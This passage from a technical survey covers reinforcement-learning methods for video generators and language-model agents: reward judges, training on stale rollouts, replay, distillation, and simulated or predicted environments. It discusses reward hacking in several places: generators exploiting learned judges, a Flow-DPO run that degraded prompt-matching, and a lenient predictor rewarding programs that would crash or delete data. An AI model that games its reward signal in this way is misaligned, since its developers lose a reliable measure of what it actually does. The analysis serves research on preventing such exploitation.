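The judges were almost equally accurate on stored clips but had quite different effects on the generator, so this accuracy is a poor guide to how a judge will behave once a generator trains against it. Most of the improvement from pass–pass ties came from people keeping the same identity throughout a clip, which is also easier if they move less.

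### Penalties and early stopping

Developers can also penalise the generator for drifting from its starting point. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) found that in image models such a penalty mainly delays the problem, since images with the same reward had similar flaws with and without it. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) reported better results with an adaptive penalty, which kept the reward high and led to fewer images with blank white backgrounds. *GARDO* (2025) proposes another remedy for image models but leaves open whether it would scale to video, which needs much more computing.

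Early stopping takes fewer resources, and the CORE and SHIFT runs suggest that it can capture most of the benefit. But it needs a reliable sign of when to stop, and the judge's score can't be that sign because it keeps rising. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, object that stopping early doesn't remove the cause of the exploitation. For weak judges, they generate images for each prompt before training and use the best scores as targets, so that training doesn't push the generator toward scores it could reach only by exploiting the judge.

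People could decide when to stop training, and this would take relatively little labeling. Comparing 200 pairs of clips at each of ten checkpoints requires 2,000 judgments, about 1% of the number used to train VideoReward.

Such checks are rare in the video work. CORE, SHIFT and SoliReward report benefits using automatic measures, some of which are themselves learned judges. Diffusion-DRF's study with human viewers is one of the few exceptions. For images, Ba and colleagues report that their method won nearly 80% of human comparisons. In *Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026), eight raters who didn't know which method had made each image chose the paper's own method 51.4% of the time, against 29.4% and 19.2% for two rivals. All three models were trained with reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't show whether any of them improved on the original.

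### Whether offline training avoids the problem

A generator trained on stored pairs isn't scored on new clips during training, so it can't learn to produce more of the strange clips that a judge overrates. A flaw in the judge does harm only if it affects the labels on clips already in the dataset.

The labels can still be wrong, and more training reinforces the errors. The VideoReward team tested this kind of training with Flow-DPO, using their judge to label the stored pairs. Their first version, derived directly from the theory, multiplied the constant β by (1 − *t*)², so the restraint on the model almost vanished at high noise levels. According to the judge, the trained model beat the original in 88% of comparisons for visual quality and 91% for motion, but only 28% for matching the prompt. The total VBench score fell from 83.2 to 80.9.

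Liu and colleagues describe this as reward hacking, although there had been no online search. The labels came from the average of the three scores, so a good-looking clip could win even if it didn't match part of the request. With a constant β, the figures were 91%, 81% and 68%, and the VBench score rose slightly to 83.4. Too much training still made the clips markedly worse, so the team trained only a small set of added parameters.

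A preference for slow clips is harder to remove, because the human verdicts themselves can contain it. *DenseDPO* reduces it by comparing clips with similar motion, so that a clip can't win just by moving less. When Ye and colleagues tested this method, the amount and quality of motion hardly changed, and the overall VBench score rose by only 0.09 points.

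## Long-running agents: late, stored and borrowed trajectories

Large systems avoid waiting for the slowest rollouts by generating and training at the same time, which developers call asynchronous training. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) measured 97 seconds per update with waiting and 26 seconds without, both on six GPUs. The drawback is staleness, which means that the model trains on rollouts generated by an earlier version of itself.

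### How rollouts become stale

A rollout ages while the model is producing it, and again while it waits in a queue. Let *v_t* be the version of the model that wrote token *t*, *c* the trainer's version when the rollout ended, and *j* its version when it trained on the rollout. The average staleness of the *T* tokens is

$$\bar{k} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(c - v_t) + (j - c)$$

Suppose an agent starts a task with version 10 of the model, receives new parameters after every update and finishes when the trainer has reached version 14. If it generated the same number of tokens with each version, its tokens are two updates old on average. If the trajectory then waits in a queue for three more updates, the average age rises to five.

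Dong, Goel and Yu (2026), in *Predicting and Controlling Staleness in Fully Asynchronous RL Training*, derive a formula for the average staleness of a whole system, counted from each rollout's first token. When the trainer is faster than the generating machines, it is

$$\text{staleness} \approx \frac{C\,M}{B} + \rho$$

*C* is the number of rollouts in progress at once, and *B* is the number used per update. *M* is the length of the longest rollout in a group divided by the average length, and ρ is the speed of generation relative to training. With *C* = 120, *B* = 240, *M* = 1.42 and ρ = 0.63, the formula gives a staleness of 1.34 updates, and the run averaged 1.26. Across six runs, staleness ranged from 1.3 to 3.6 updates, and the formula's predictions were off by at most 0.27 updates.

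The average length of a rollout doesn't appear in the formula. Longer rollouts take more time to finish, but each batch also takes more time to fill, so the number of updates during a rollout stays the same. If the developer accepts slower updates, tasks that all take ten hours produce no staler data than tasks that all take ten minutes. Uneven lengths do affect staleness, because GRPO can't use a group until its slowest rollout ends.

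Some staleness is easy to avoid. Dong and colleagues compared two otherwise similar runs and found that halving the queue's capacity cut staleness from 3.1 updates to 2.0 and hardly changed the time per update.

### How much staleness training can stand

In *Stale but Stable*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model at a lag of one update and at a lag of eight. Its benchmark score stayed near 0.30 at a lag of one, but at a lag of eight it rose to about 0.34 and then fell to about 0.14 by update 449.

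An age limit alone can't rule out such a collapse, because eight updates can change the model a little or a lot. Song, Xu and colleagues (*Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, 2026) varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and how many updates passed before the generating machines received new parameters. They trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on mathematics, using GRPO without extra corrections. The table shows the update at which the average reward collapsed, which was the same for both models.

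| Updates between transfers | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Stability depended on the product of the interval and the learning rate, so doubling the interval roughly halves the largest safe learning rate. Further runs placed the stability boundary for this product between 2.56 × 10⁻⁶ and 3.2 × 10⁻⁶. Among the unstable runs, a lower learning rate only delayed the collapse, so rewards can rise for hundreds of updates in a run that later collapses.

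The collapse times are approximate because Song and colleagues could date each collapse only to the nearest transfer. The constants also depend on the setup. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model took twice as long to collapse at each learning rate that caused collapse, and Li and colleagues trained at 10⁻⁶ for 300 updates.

If the rule holds at much longer lags, the length of the rollouts would limit how fast a model could learn slow tasks, even if asynchronous training kept the GPUs busy. Suppose that rollouts take ten hours. With one update an hour, the data are about ten updates old. Updating every six minutes makes them about 100 updates old, so each update has to be a tenth of the size, and the model changes no faster per day.

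### Age limits, clipping and discarded rollouts

The simplest correction is to limit the age of rollouts. Li and colleagues found that looser limits slowed early learning, most clearly when the limit was eight updates. However, a strict limit mostly discards long rollouts, which are the oldest by the time they finish and often come from harder tasks. Dong and colleagues observed this bias towards short rollouts, and prefer to drop the oldest group whenever the queue is full.

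Li and colleagues' method, PACE, discards rollouts only when the queue holds more than the trainer needs. If the target is 100 rollouts and the queue holds 150, it aims to discard about a third. It chooses them by a score, which is the number of model updates made while the rollout was waiting plus *F* times the number made while it was being generated. *F* lies between 0 and 1, and is small if newer versions of the model still give the text written so far about the same probability. PACE can therefore keep a long rollout if the model hasn't changed in ways that affect it.

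They compared PACE with M2PO, a method by Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2025) that ignores the tokens with the most extreme probability ratios. The table gives the average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. The model that could run code had 4 billion parameters and the other had 8 billion.

| Training | Without tools | With code execution |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 41.1% | 45.1% |
| Asynchronous, uncorrected | 36.3% | 29.2% |
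| M2PO | 38.8% | 39.1% |
| PACE | 41.3% | 47.9% |

Staleness lowered scores by 5 points without tools and 16 with them. PACE recovered the full loss in both cases and added only two seconds to each update. These scores come from each run's best checkpoint, so PACE's lead over synchronous training may not mean much. Time in the queue seems to have caused most of the loss, because a version of PACE that did not account for it scored no better than uncorrected training on the tasks without tools.

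GRPO's built-in safeguard is to clip, or cap, each token's probability ratio *r*. Each token contributes

$$\min\big(r A,\; \text{clip}(r,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where *A* is the advantage. With ε = 0.2, training stops pushing a good token upwards once its probability has risen by more than 20%.

Yang and colleagues tighten this limit for the tenth of tokens whose probabilities have moved furthest. If *u* is the size of log *r* and *q* is the value that marks the top tenth, the new limit is

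$$\varepsilon' = \frac{\varepsilon}{1 + (u/q)^2}$$

A token just above *q* keeps half its range, and one at twice *q* keeps a fifth. The rule responds to drift instead of age, so it also covers mismatches not caused by lag, such as numerical differences between the software that generates text and the software that trains the model.

Combined with a fix for one of those differences, the method reached best scores on a mathematics competition of 35.8% at a lag of one and 34.8% at a lag of eight. But a high best score is weak evidence of stability, since the run that collapsed had also peaked near 34%.

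Per-token limits don't correct for outdated histories. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps or discards each rollout as a whole, based on the model's average drift over the rollout's tokens. It also samples each task only once and compares the rollout's reward with the batch average, so no rollout has to wait for the rest of a group. For agents with slow tasks, this removes one of the main causes of staleness.

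Training stayed stable for 6,000 updates at a lag of about four, and for 1,450 updates on a 30-billion-parameter model at a lag of about eight. At an equal number of rollouts, the larger model averaged 67.1% on mathematics with a Python tool, compared with 60.3% for GRPO at a lag of about one. A smaller model trained with GRPO stopped using the tool altogether within about 200 updates. Without the filter for drift, accuracy improved until about 4,000 updates and then stopped, and most of the shorter experiments described here would have ended too early to show this flaw.

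Some methods may tolerate far more staleness. Zheng and colleagues report that M2PO lost no accuracy on data at least 256 updates old, although in the PACE comparison it recovered only a little over half of the loss caused by staleness. *Asynchrony Is Nearly Free for Evolution Strategies on Long-Horizon LLM Agentic Tasks* (Hoy, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids probability ratios. It makes many slightly altered copies of the model, scores each one and moves the parameters towards the better copies. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, accuracy fell only slightly even when every score was stale. However, the method needs many trial runs, which is a serious drawback if each run takes hours.

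### Using a rollout more than once

A trainer that accepts rollouts a few updates old could also keep them and train on them again. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, calls current practice "overwhelmingly on-policy" and notes that sampling from a language model takes relatively few resources, since it only requires running the model. This is a weaker reason to stay on-policy when agents have to wait for slow tools.

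*Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay* examines reusing recent rollouts from a replay buffer. It concludes that strict on-policy sampling is wasteful when generation takes a lot of compute, and that a well-designed buffer greatly reduces that compute without making the final model worse. *RL Experience Replay* (2026), a blog post about the study, reports a reduction of up to 40% in tests that included a 7-billion-parameter model learning mathematics.

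In one configuration from the blog post, five GPUs generate rollouts and three train, instead of six and two. If the original split kept all eight GPUs busy, generating a rollout takes three times as much GPU time as training on it. The new split then uses each rollout 1.8 times on average, which is fairly light reuse, and cuts the total GPU time per update by a third.

The study's theory gives the best amount of reuse as

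$$y = \sqrt{\frac{\mu}{s + 1/x}}$$

where *y* is the number of rollouts trained on for each new one, and μ is the cost of generating a rollout relative to training on it. *x* is the number of updates that a rollout stays in the buffer, and *s* measures how strongly the stored rollouts are correlated. For a fixed *x*, generation that is four times as expensive justifies twice as much reuse.

The slowest agent tasks shouldn't necessarily reuse rollouts the most. Long rollouts may stop being useful after fewer updates, because their probability ratios become extreme sooner. The formula accounts for this only through the choice of *x*, and the main tests used mathematics problems with no slow tools.

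Reusing old rollouts had some benefits besides the savings. The blog post reports that it delayed or prevented collapse, and that accuracy improved more when the model had several attempts at a problem than when it had one. Old incorrect rollouts did more harm than old correct ones, so reserving part of the buffer for correct rollouts helped.

Careless reuse of old rollouts can still destabilise training. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (Yoo, Park and colleagues, 2026) aims to prevent this by keeping all the fresh rollouts in every batch, adding old ones with large advantages and deleting any that exceed an age limit. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stores complete agent episodes and lowers their replay priority as they age.

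As Shen and colleagues' experiment suggested, rollouts from a finished run can also train the starting model again. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) reports that repeating the original reinforcement learning on these saved rollouts generally led to collapse, but imitating them in their original order, both correct and incorrect, matched the original run's performance. Imitating only the rollouts from the last few updates was often enough. Much of the expense of reinforcement learning may therefore come from finding good behaviour rather than learning it.

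### OffSeeker and the cost of web searches

Deep research agents answer difficult questions by searching the web, often over dozens of steps. *OffSeeker* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that such agents don't need online reinforcement learning, and objects mainly to its expense. In the paper's test, 50 GRPO updates of an 8-billion-parameter model cost about $350 in search fees, and each update took 20 to 30 minutes.

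Search fees were a small part of the total cost. Each update used 128 tasks with eight rollouts each, so the searches for one rollout cost less than a cent. The run occupied 64 GPUs for 17 to 25 hours, or about 1,070 to 1,600 GPU-hours, which would cost $5,300 to $8,000 at $5 per GPU-hour. The run's H20 GPUs may rent for much less, but even at $1 per GPU-hour they would have cost at least three times as much as the searches.

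OffSeeker learned from stored data. Zhou and colleagues had proprietary models answer questions by researching them on the live web, kept 33,000 good trajectories and trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate them. They then had the trained model attempt tasks several times, used another language model to score the attempts, and made 21,000 pairs for DPO from the best and worst. These pairs came from the model's own outputs, so they were close to on-policy when DPO began.

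The paper lists OffSeeker's search fees as zero, but it counts only searches made during online reinforcement learning, not those used to generate the 33,000 trajectories. At the paper's price of $1 per thousand searches and 11 to 15 searches per trajectory, those searches would have cost about $370 to $500. That is as much as the 50 GRPO updates cost, and it excludes discarded trajectories, the attempts used for DPO and the fees for the proprietary models.

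Reusing stored data still saves money. Zhou and colleagues estimate that the searches for full online runs of two rival agents cost more than $2,900 and $4,300. They released their own trajectories, which other developers can use without paying for the searches again.

OffSeeker scored 26.6% on BrowseComp-zh, a set of hard research questions in Chinese. WebSailor-32B, an online-trained agent four times OffSeeker's size, scored slightly lower at 25.5%. WebExplorer-8B, an online-trained agent the same size as OffSeeker, scored 31.8%, though OffSeeker beat it on three of the other five benchmarks.

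The same results show what a second stage of training added to three agents already trained by imitation. The English column is for BrowseComp, the original English benchmark.

| Agent | Second stage | Chinese questions | English questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffSeeker-8B | DPO on stored pairs | 24.2 → 26.6 | 10.6 → 12.8 |
| DeepDive-9B | Online reinforcement learning | 15.7 → 15.1 | 5.6 → 6.3 |
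| WebSailor-v2 (30B) | Online reinforcement learning | 28.3 → 44.1 | 24.4 → 35.3 |

WebSailor-v2's gain of nearly 16 points is hard to reconcile with the claim that online training is unnecessary. But DeepDive gained nothing on the Chinese questions and little on the English ones, so training with live searches doesn't guarantee an improvement. The three agents differ in size, data and training method, so it's impossible to tell why WebSailor-v2 benefited so much more than DeepDive. Zhou and colleagues ran GRPO mainly to measure its cost, and 50 updates are too few to show whether it would eventually have improved their model more than DPO did.

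### A few steps from a stronger model

OffSeeker imitated stored trajectories from stronger models, so its training data had no corrections for its own mistakes. DAgger was designed to provide these corrections by having an expert label the states the student reaches. With language models, a larger model can act as the expert for a smaller student, and the developer pays for every token the expert writes.

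*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* applies this idea to software tasks. The student starts the task and an expert model takes over partway through. In a common version, the expert continues to the end and the developer keeps only the successful runs. If the student goes wrong at step 10 of a 40-step task, the expert generates the remaining 30 steps, and the developer discards them if the run fails.

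*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (Ye, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared this with letting the teacher take only a few steps and keeping all of them, regardless of how the task would have ended. On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, the student did better with these short continuations than with the best set of full demonstrations. Running the teacher cost an estimated 20% less on HotpotQA and 83% less on a set of terminal tasks. In the household game ALFWorld, five-step continuations used 22% fewer teacher tokens than full ones, with little loss of accuracy.

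Calling the teacher only when the student has failed also reduces cost. On HotpotQA, this matched the accuracy of the common version at 30% lower cost. It requires a grader to identify the failures, whereas short, unfiltered continuations need no grader.

These savings apply only to running the teacher. As with DAgger, the student still has to act in the real environment, so the developer saves less if the tools are the slow part.

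### Replaying a teacher's history

Prefix replay removes the environment from the student's training. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) starts with complete trajectories a teacher has already recorded. Suppose that in one of them the teacher looked up two calendars, found a free half-hour and booked it. During training, the student might see the history up to the second lookup and write the next action.

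The teacher model gives its own probabilities for each token the student wrote, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them without executing the action. The student therefore gets feedback on every token, whereas GRPO gives one reward for the whole rollout. The student made no tool calls during training, and each rollout was at least four times faster than with a live environment. If the teacher was trained by reinforcement learning, its old rollouts can supply the histories, so no new ones need to be collected.

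The student's action is on-policy, but the history before it is not. Liao and colleagues describe the resulting trade-off with a bound on the gap between this training objective and the ideal one:

$$\text{gap} \le \sum_t \big(2B \cdot \mathrm{TV}_t + \epsilon_t\big)$$

TV_t measures how much the histories used at step *t* differ from those the student would produce, on a scale from 0 to 1. The term ε_t is the average error that comes from trusting the teacher on those histories, and *B* is the largest possible loss.

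If the student produces its own histories, TV_t is zero. But after the student has made several mistakes, the teacher may face a situation it has never seen, such as a calendar full of half-cancelled meetings, and give poor advice. If the teacher produces the histories, ε_t is small, but the student gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes. The student's histories work well when the two models are similar or the task is short, but the teacher's can be better when the teacher is much stronger or the task is longer.

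The mismatch grows with each step because the student becomes less likely to have followed the teacher's path. Liao and colleagues therefore train most often on early steps, choosing step *t* with a probability proportional to κ^*t*, where κ is at most 1. The method did better than training in a live environment on mathematics when the teacher was much stronger than the student, and roughly matched it on search tasks.

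This schedule rarely trains on the later steps of long tasks. If κ is 0.8, training uses the first step about seven times as often as the tenth, and about 56,000 times as often as the fiftieth. *Collect for Coverage, Replay with Evidence* (2026) reports that the schedule doesn't transfer well to tasks with tens or hundreds of turns. It proposes recording some trajectories by having the teacher continue from situations the student has reached. The developer then needs the live environment to collect the trajectories, but not to train on them.

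Developers can also shorten the part of the task the student performs. *Look Ahead Before You Distill* (2026) describes a curriculum that replays most of a successful trajectory and lets the student finish it, with the student's share growing during training. *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) instead uses only the beginning of each rollout at first and extends it later. The student then generates less, and the teacher doesn't advise on late steps until the student can reach them in a sensible state.

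The best method depends on which part of the rollout is expensive. Prefix replay suits slow or expensive tools if someone has already recorded good trajectories, while short continuations suit an expensive teacher. Neither is much use to the developer of the strongest model available, which has no better model to borrow from and must rely on its own late or stored rollouts.

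## Simulated tools and predicted results for agents

A developer without a better model to learn from can still avoid slow tools by simulating them. The agent in training chooses every action itself, as in ordinary on-policy training, but a language model writes the web page, error message or test result that comes back. In the formula for the probability of a rollout, π stays the same and a prediction replaces *T*, the environment's response.

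Researchers call the predictor a world model. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of world models that work in text, define one as a function

$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = \mathcal{M}(s_t, a_t)$$

that takes the current state and an action and returns a description of the next state. (Robot simulators often predict video instead, and scientific surrogates predict measurements.)

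Each rollout needs its own copy of a real tool, whereas many rollouts can share one world model on the same GPUs. How much this saves depends on the tool. The meeting agent's calendar replies at once and costs almost nothing to run, so using a language model instead would make each call slower and more expensive. But someone has to build the calendar first, which can cost far more than running it. For office software, simulation therefore saves mainly the cost of building the environment, while for machine-learning experiments it saves the cost of running them.

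### How a language model plays a website

*LLMs as Scalable, General-Purpose Simulators For Evolving Digital Agent Training* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model simulates the pages an agent sees. If the agent types "sneakers" into a shop's search box, the model first writes a one-line overview of the next page, such as a list of search results for sneakers. It then drafts the page's contents in prose and converts the draft into a structured list of buttons, links and text, with a screen position for each. Ordinary code handles actions with a fixed outcome, such as scrolling.

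A teacher model explored these invented pages, and the student learned from its trajectories by SFT, so the data were off-policy as well as synthetic. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced DreamGym, in which the learning agent itself acts in the simulation. The simulator is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on stored trajectories from the real environments. At each step, it receives the task, the history so far, the agent's action and a few similar steps from a store of past experience. It reasons in writing about what the action would do, then produces the next page as a short list of elements without the underlying HTML. At the end, it gives a reward of 1 if it predicts that the agent has completed the task, and 0 otherwise.

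The same model also writes new tasks. It starts from those with the highest variance in reward,

$$V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i - \bar{r})^2$$

where *r_i* is the reward of rollout *i* and *r̄* is the average over *n* rollouts. With rewards of 0 and 1, the variance is highest when half the attempts succeed. A GRPO group is then least likely to be unanimous, so fewer rollouts go to waste.

### What DreamGym gained

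The DreamGym team trained three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on WebShop, ALFWorld and WebArena (a set of realistic websites). The table gives the average success rate of the three models, and "real" in it means the benchmark's own software.

| Training | Real steps used | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on demonstrations | 20,000 | 33.3% | 67.2% | 6.3% |
| GRPO in the real environment | 80,000 | 64.4% | 72.0% | 6.5% |
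| GRPO in DreamGym | 0 | 63.8% | 66.5% | 11.7% |
| DreamGym, then the real environment | 5,000 | 72.5% | 74.4% | 11.6% |

Simulated training nearly matched real training on WebShop and fell 5.5 points short on ALFWorld. Combining the two gave the best results on both, with a sixteenth of the real steps that real training alone used. The zero in the table doesn't count the stored real trajectories used to train the simulator, though the simulator may not need many. In a separate test on WebShop, 10,000 recorded steps were enough for the agent to pass 50%.

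Simulation looks most useful on WebArena, because the real benchmark is slow and difficult to reset. Chen and colleagues write that success there exceeded 30%, but their results table gives 9.1% to 14.5% for agents trained only in DreamGym, which is still well above what training on the real sites achieved. But much of the gain may come from the choice of tasks. Without the task generator, success on WebArena fell from 13.3% to 7.3%, the same rate the 3-billion-parameter model reached by training on the real sites. Removing the simulator's written reasoning had the same effect.

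### Simia and the helpful error message

Simia's simulator, unlike DreamGym's, needs no training data. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) prompted OpenAI's o4-mini with the tools' specifications and reply format, one example trajectory and the history so far. The model generated each tool reply and judged at the end whether the agent had succeeded.

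The approach was tested on OfficeBench, whose tasks combine applications such as a calendar, email and a spreadsheet. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained first by SFT on invented trajectories, then with GRPO on tasks that needed only one application. The test tasks required two or three applications.

| Training | Two applications | Three applications |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 57.8% | 27.3% |
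| SFT, then GRPO with real software | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| SFT, then GRPO with simulated software | 64.7% | 34.5% |

Training in the simulated office may have worked better because its error messages were more informative. When an agent proposed an unsuitable meeting time, the real software returned a short, fixed failure message, whereas the message generated by o4-mini gave the reason, an overlap with a lunch break. The agent could then correct its mistake and earn the reward, which gave GRPO a success to reinforce.

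The margin is small, though. The scores are consistent with about 50 two-application tasks, so a 4-point lead would be about two tasks. On τ²-Bench, which tests customer service for an airline and a shop, GRPO in simulation raised scores only 2 to 3 points above SFT, and the Simia team did not compare it with training in the real environment. If the real software's messages are the problem, a developer could also rewrite them and keep the real calendar.

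### A thousand invented trajectories

Simulated rollouts can also serve as examples for SFT. To test how good such examples are, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the same agent to collect 1,000 successful trajectories from a real environment and 1,000 from a learned simulator, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each set. The simulated trajectories worked as well as the real ones on SciWorld, a text game about laboratory experiments, and about as well on WebShop. On SciWorld, combining both sets worked better than using either alone.

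The simulator had itself learned from 40,000 real trajectories for SciWorld and 70,000 for WebShop, so it saves real interaction only if the developer uses it to generate far more than 1,000 trajectories. The simulator also labeled which of its own trajectories succeeded, and those labels can be wrong. In another text game, TextWorld, one simulator recorded a success for GPT-4o-mini on every task, but only 69% succeeded when the researchers replayed the same actions in the real game.

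Errors of this kind depend on which agent is acting. The simulators had learned mostly from GPT-4o's behaviour and were less reliable for weaker agents, whose odd choices took them into situations missing from the data. This matters for on-policy training, which starts with a weaker agent. Adding trajectories from several agents to the training data helped. For GPT-4o-mini on SciWorld, the success rate of replayed actions rose from 49% to 81% of the rate the agent achieved by acting in the real game.

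Open-ended environments are harder to simulate because the model has to invent facts. On WebShop, replayed trajectories from GPT-4o succeeded 56% as often as its real ones because the simulator made up products that the shop didn't sell. When each rollout began with real search results, the figure rose to nearly 100%.

*Agent-World* (2026) provides evidence that skills learned in simulation may not transfer widely. An 8-billion-parameter agent trained in a language-model simulator did well on τ²-Bench but poorly on two broader tests of tool use, BFCL V4 and MCP-Mark. *Agent-World* instead has language models write the tools as programs that run on a database, so a booking made at step 3 is still there at step 10. A model that invents each reply can't guarantee this. The team built 1,978 environments this way, and an agent of the same size trained in them scored 61.8% on τ²-Bench and 51.4%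 on BFCL V4. It scored only 8.9% on MCP-Mark, so small agents may struggle on that test however they are trained.

### Predicting the result of an experiment

Sandboxes add little to the cost of training most coding agents. They add more when the agent's job is to run machine-learning experiments, because each attempt trains a model and needs its own GPU. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) developed World Model RL for this case.

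The agents enter past competitions from Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete to make the best predictions from a dataset. An agent writes a program, sees the result and tries again, up to four times. Each program may run for up to 20 minutes. The score is the percentile the agent would have reached on the competition's leaderboard. Each update uses eight rollouts of each of eight tasks.

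World Model RL replaces most of these runs with predictions from the agent's original language model, which stays unchanged during training. The predictor reads the program and makes eight checks, such as whether the file names match the data and whether the program would finish in time. A failed check limits the score. If none fails, a final check estimates the quality of the solution. The predictor also imitates the message the agent would have seen. In one example, a program used the name of a variable as if it were a folder, and the predictor produced the error that Python would have raised.

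### Why bias leaves an error floor

Yang and colleagues split a predicted score into three parts:

$$\hat{r}(\tau) = r(\tau) + b(\tau) + \xi(\tau)$$

Here *r* is the true score of rollout τ, *b* is the bias and ξ is the noise. Suppose a program would score 0.30 if someone ran it, and the predictor gives it 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45 on three occasions. If the predictor's long-run average for this program is 0.40, the bias is 0.10 and the noise on the three occasions is −0.05, 0 and 0.05.

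Noise in the predicted results pushes the model in a different direction each time, so much of it cancels over many updates. Bias is harmful when the predictor favours one kind of program over another, because it keeps pushing the model the same way. If the bias is equal for all eight rollouts of a task, GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's average reward.

The predictor is likely to pass some programs that would crash, because its instructions include the words "DEFAULT TO PASS" and warn that wrongly failing a working program is worse than missing an error. Suppose a group contains a working program, which the predictor correctly scores at 0.30, and a program that would crash, which it scores at 0.40 because it missed the fault. Training then makes the agent more likely to write the crashing program. More training only makes the agent better at writing programs that the predictor scores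 highly, whether or not they run.

The paper's proof expresses this as a limit on the gap between the agent's average score and the best possible one. With the constants gathered together, it is

$$\text{gap after } T \text{ updates} \;\le\; \Delta_0\,(1 - c_1\gamma)^T + c_2 B^2 + c_3\,\gamma V$$

Here γ is the size of each update, Δ₀ is the gap at the start, *B* is the largest bias, and *V* is the variance of an update, including the effect of the noise. The positive constants *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃ depend on the model and the task. The first term shrinks as training continues, and the last term shrinks as updates get smaller. The middle term is the error floor, which neither longer training nor smaller updates can remove because it doesn't depend on *T* or γ.

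The formula gives only an upper limit, so a particular run may do better. The proof also assumes that training can't get stuck at a mediocre solution, an assumption that is unlikely to hold exactly for a language model.

### Running a tenth of the groups

To estimate the bias, the developer has to know some true scores. World Model RL therefore executes about 10% of the groups for real, and at least one of the eight in each update. Every rollout in such a group supplies a pair of scores, one predicted and one true. The method then fits a curve *f* to all the pairs collected so far:

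$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_j \big(f(\hat{r}_j) - r_j\big)^2$$

The curve may have any shape as long as it never falls. If programs with a predicted score of 0.5 turn out to score 0.3 on average, later predictions of 0.5 count as 0.3. The correction begins after 200 pairs, and the method refits the curve after every 64 new pairs. In the theory, the error floor then approaches zero as real results accumulate.

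The method also gives the real groups more weight in each update, because their scores contain no prediction noise. After the initial phase, they count about twice as much as predicted groups, and up to four times as much if the predictions get worse. Yang and colleagues say that training falls back towards ordinary GRPO when the predictions are useless. Most of this protection comes from the curve, which becomes nearly flat when the predictions contain no information, so all rollouts in a predicted group get almost the same score and an advantage near zero. The weights alone wouldn't be enough, because with one real group in eight, the predicted groups always keep at least 64% of the total weight.

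The table shows the average leaderboard percentiles of agents with 4 and 9 billion parameters on 14 competitions they had not trained on.

| Training | 4B GPU-hours | 4B score | 9B GPU-hours | 9B score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.3 | – | 9.6 |
| Real execution | 883 | 15.2 | 1,174 | 18.8 |
| Predictions alone | 269 | 12.9 | 330 | 16.1 |
| Uncorrected mixture | not reported | 13.5 | not reported | 16.8 |
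| Corrected mixture | 286 | 16.4 | 349 | 21.6 |

At $5 per GPU-hour, the corrected run costs $1,430 for the smaller agent, compared with $4,415 for real execution. Using predictions alone lost 2.3 to 2.7 points. Adding real results without a correction recovered only 0.6 to 0.7 of those points, so the real results were mainly useful for identifying how the predictions were wrong. The scores were 15.7 and 19.4 with the curve but no extra weight for real groups, and 14.9 and 18.0 with the extra weight but no curve.

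### Why the corrected version could beat real execution

The theory doesn't explain why the corrected agents did better than those that ran every program. It proves that combining real and predicted groups gives a less noisy update than using predicted groups alone. But ordinary training has eight real groups in every update, and replacing seven of them with noisier ones can't reduce the noise, so the theory predicts that the corrected agents would at best do equally well.

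Predictions may contain information that a real run doesn't. If all eight programs in a group crash, they all score zero and the group provides no training signal for GRPO. The predictor may still rate some of them above others, and if the higher-rated programs tend to be closer to working, the ratings provide a useful signal. This would matter most for weak agents, whose programs often crash.

The invented error messages may also be more helpful than real ones, as they seem to have been in Simia. But the agents trained on predictions alone received the same kind of messages and still did worse than those with real execution, so the messages can't be the whole explanation.

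The corrected version's lead over real execution may be partly luck, since 14 competitions is a small test. Each score averages eight attempts per competition, which reduces chance variation in testing but not in training. However, the corrected version led for both agents, and it also led on DSBench, a separate set of 60 data-science tasks, where the two agents scored 28.8 and 32.8, against 25.7 and 31.2 with real execution. The safest conclusion is that the correction removed the loss from using predictions, though it is still unclear whether it reliably does better than real execution.

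### Errors that the average hides

The curve corrects the average score of all programs with the same prediction, so if the predictor gave a sound program and a dangerous one both 0.8, their corrected scores will also be the same.

Suppose one rollout in 1,000 contains a serious fault that the predictor always misses, such as a command that deletes the original data. In 100 updates, the agent produces 6,400 rollouts, about six of which have the fault, but the developer executes only 800. If the faults occur independently, there is a 45% chance that none of the executed rollouts has one. Even if one does, its true score of zero barely changes the curve. Among 200 pairs with a prediction near 0.8, it lowers the average by 0.004, and this reduction applies equally to the 199 sound programs.

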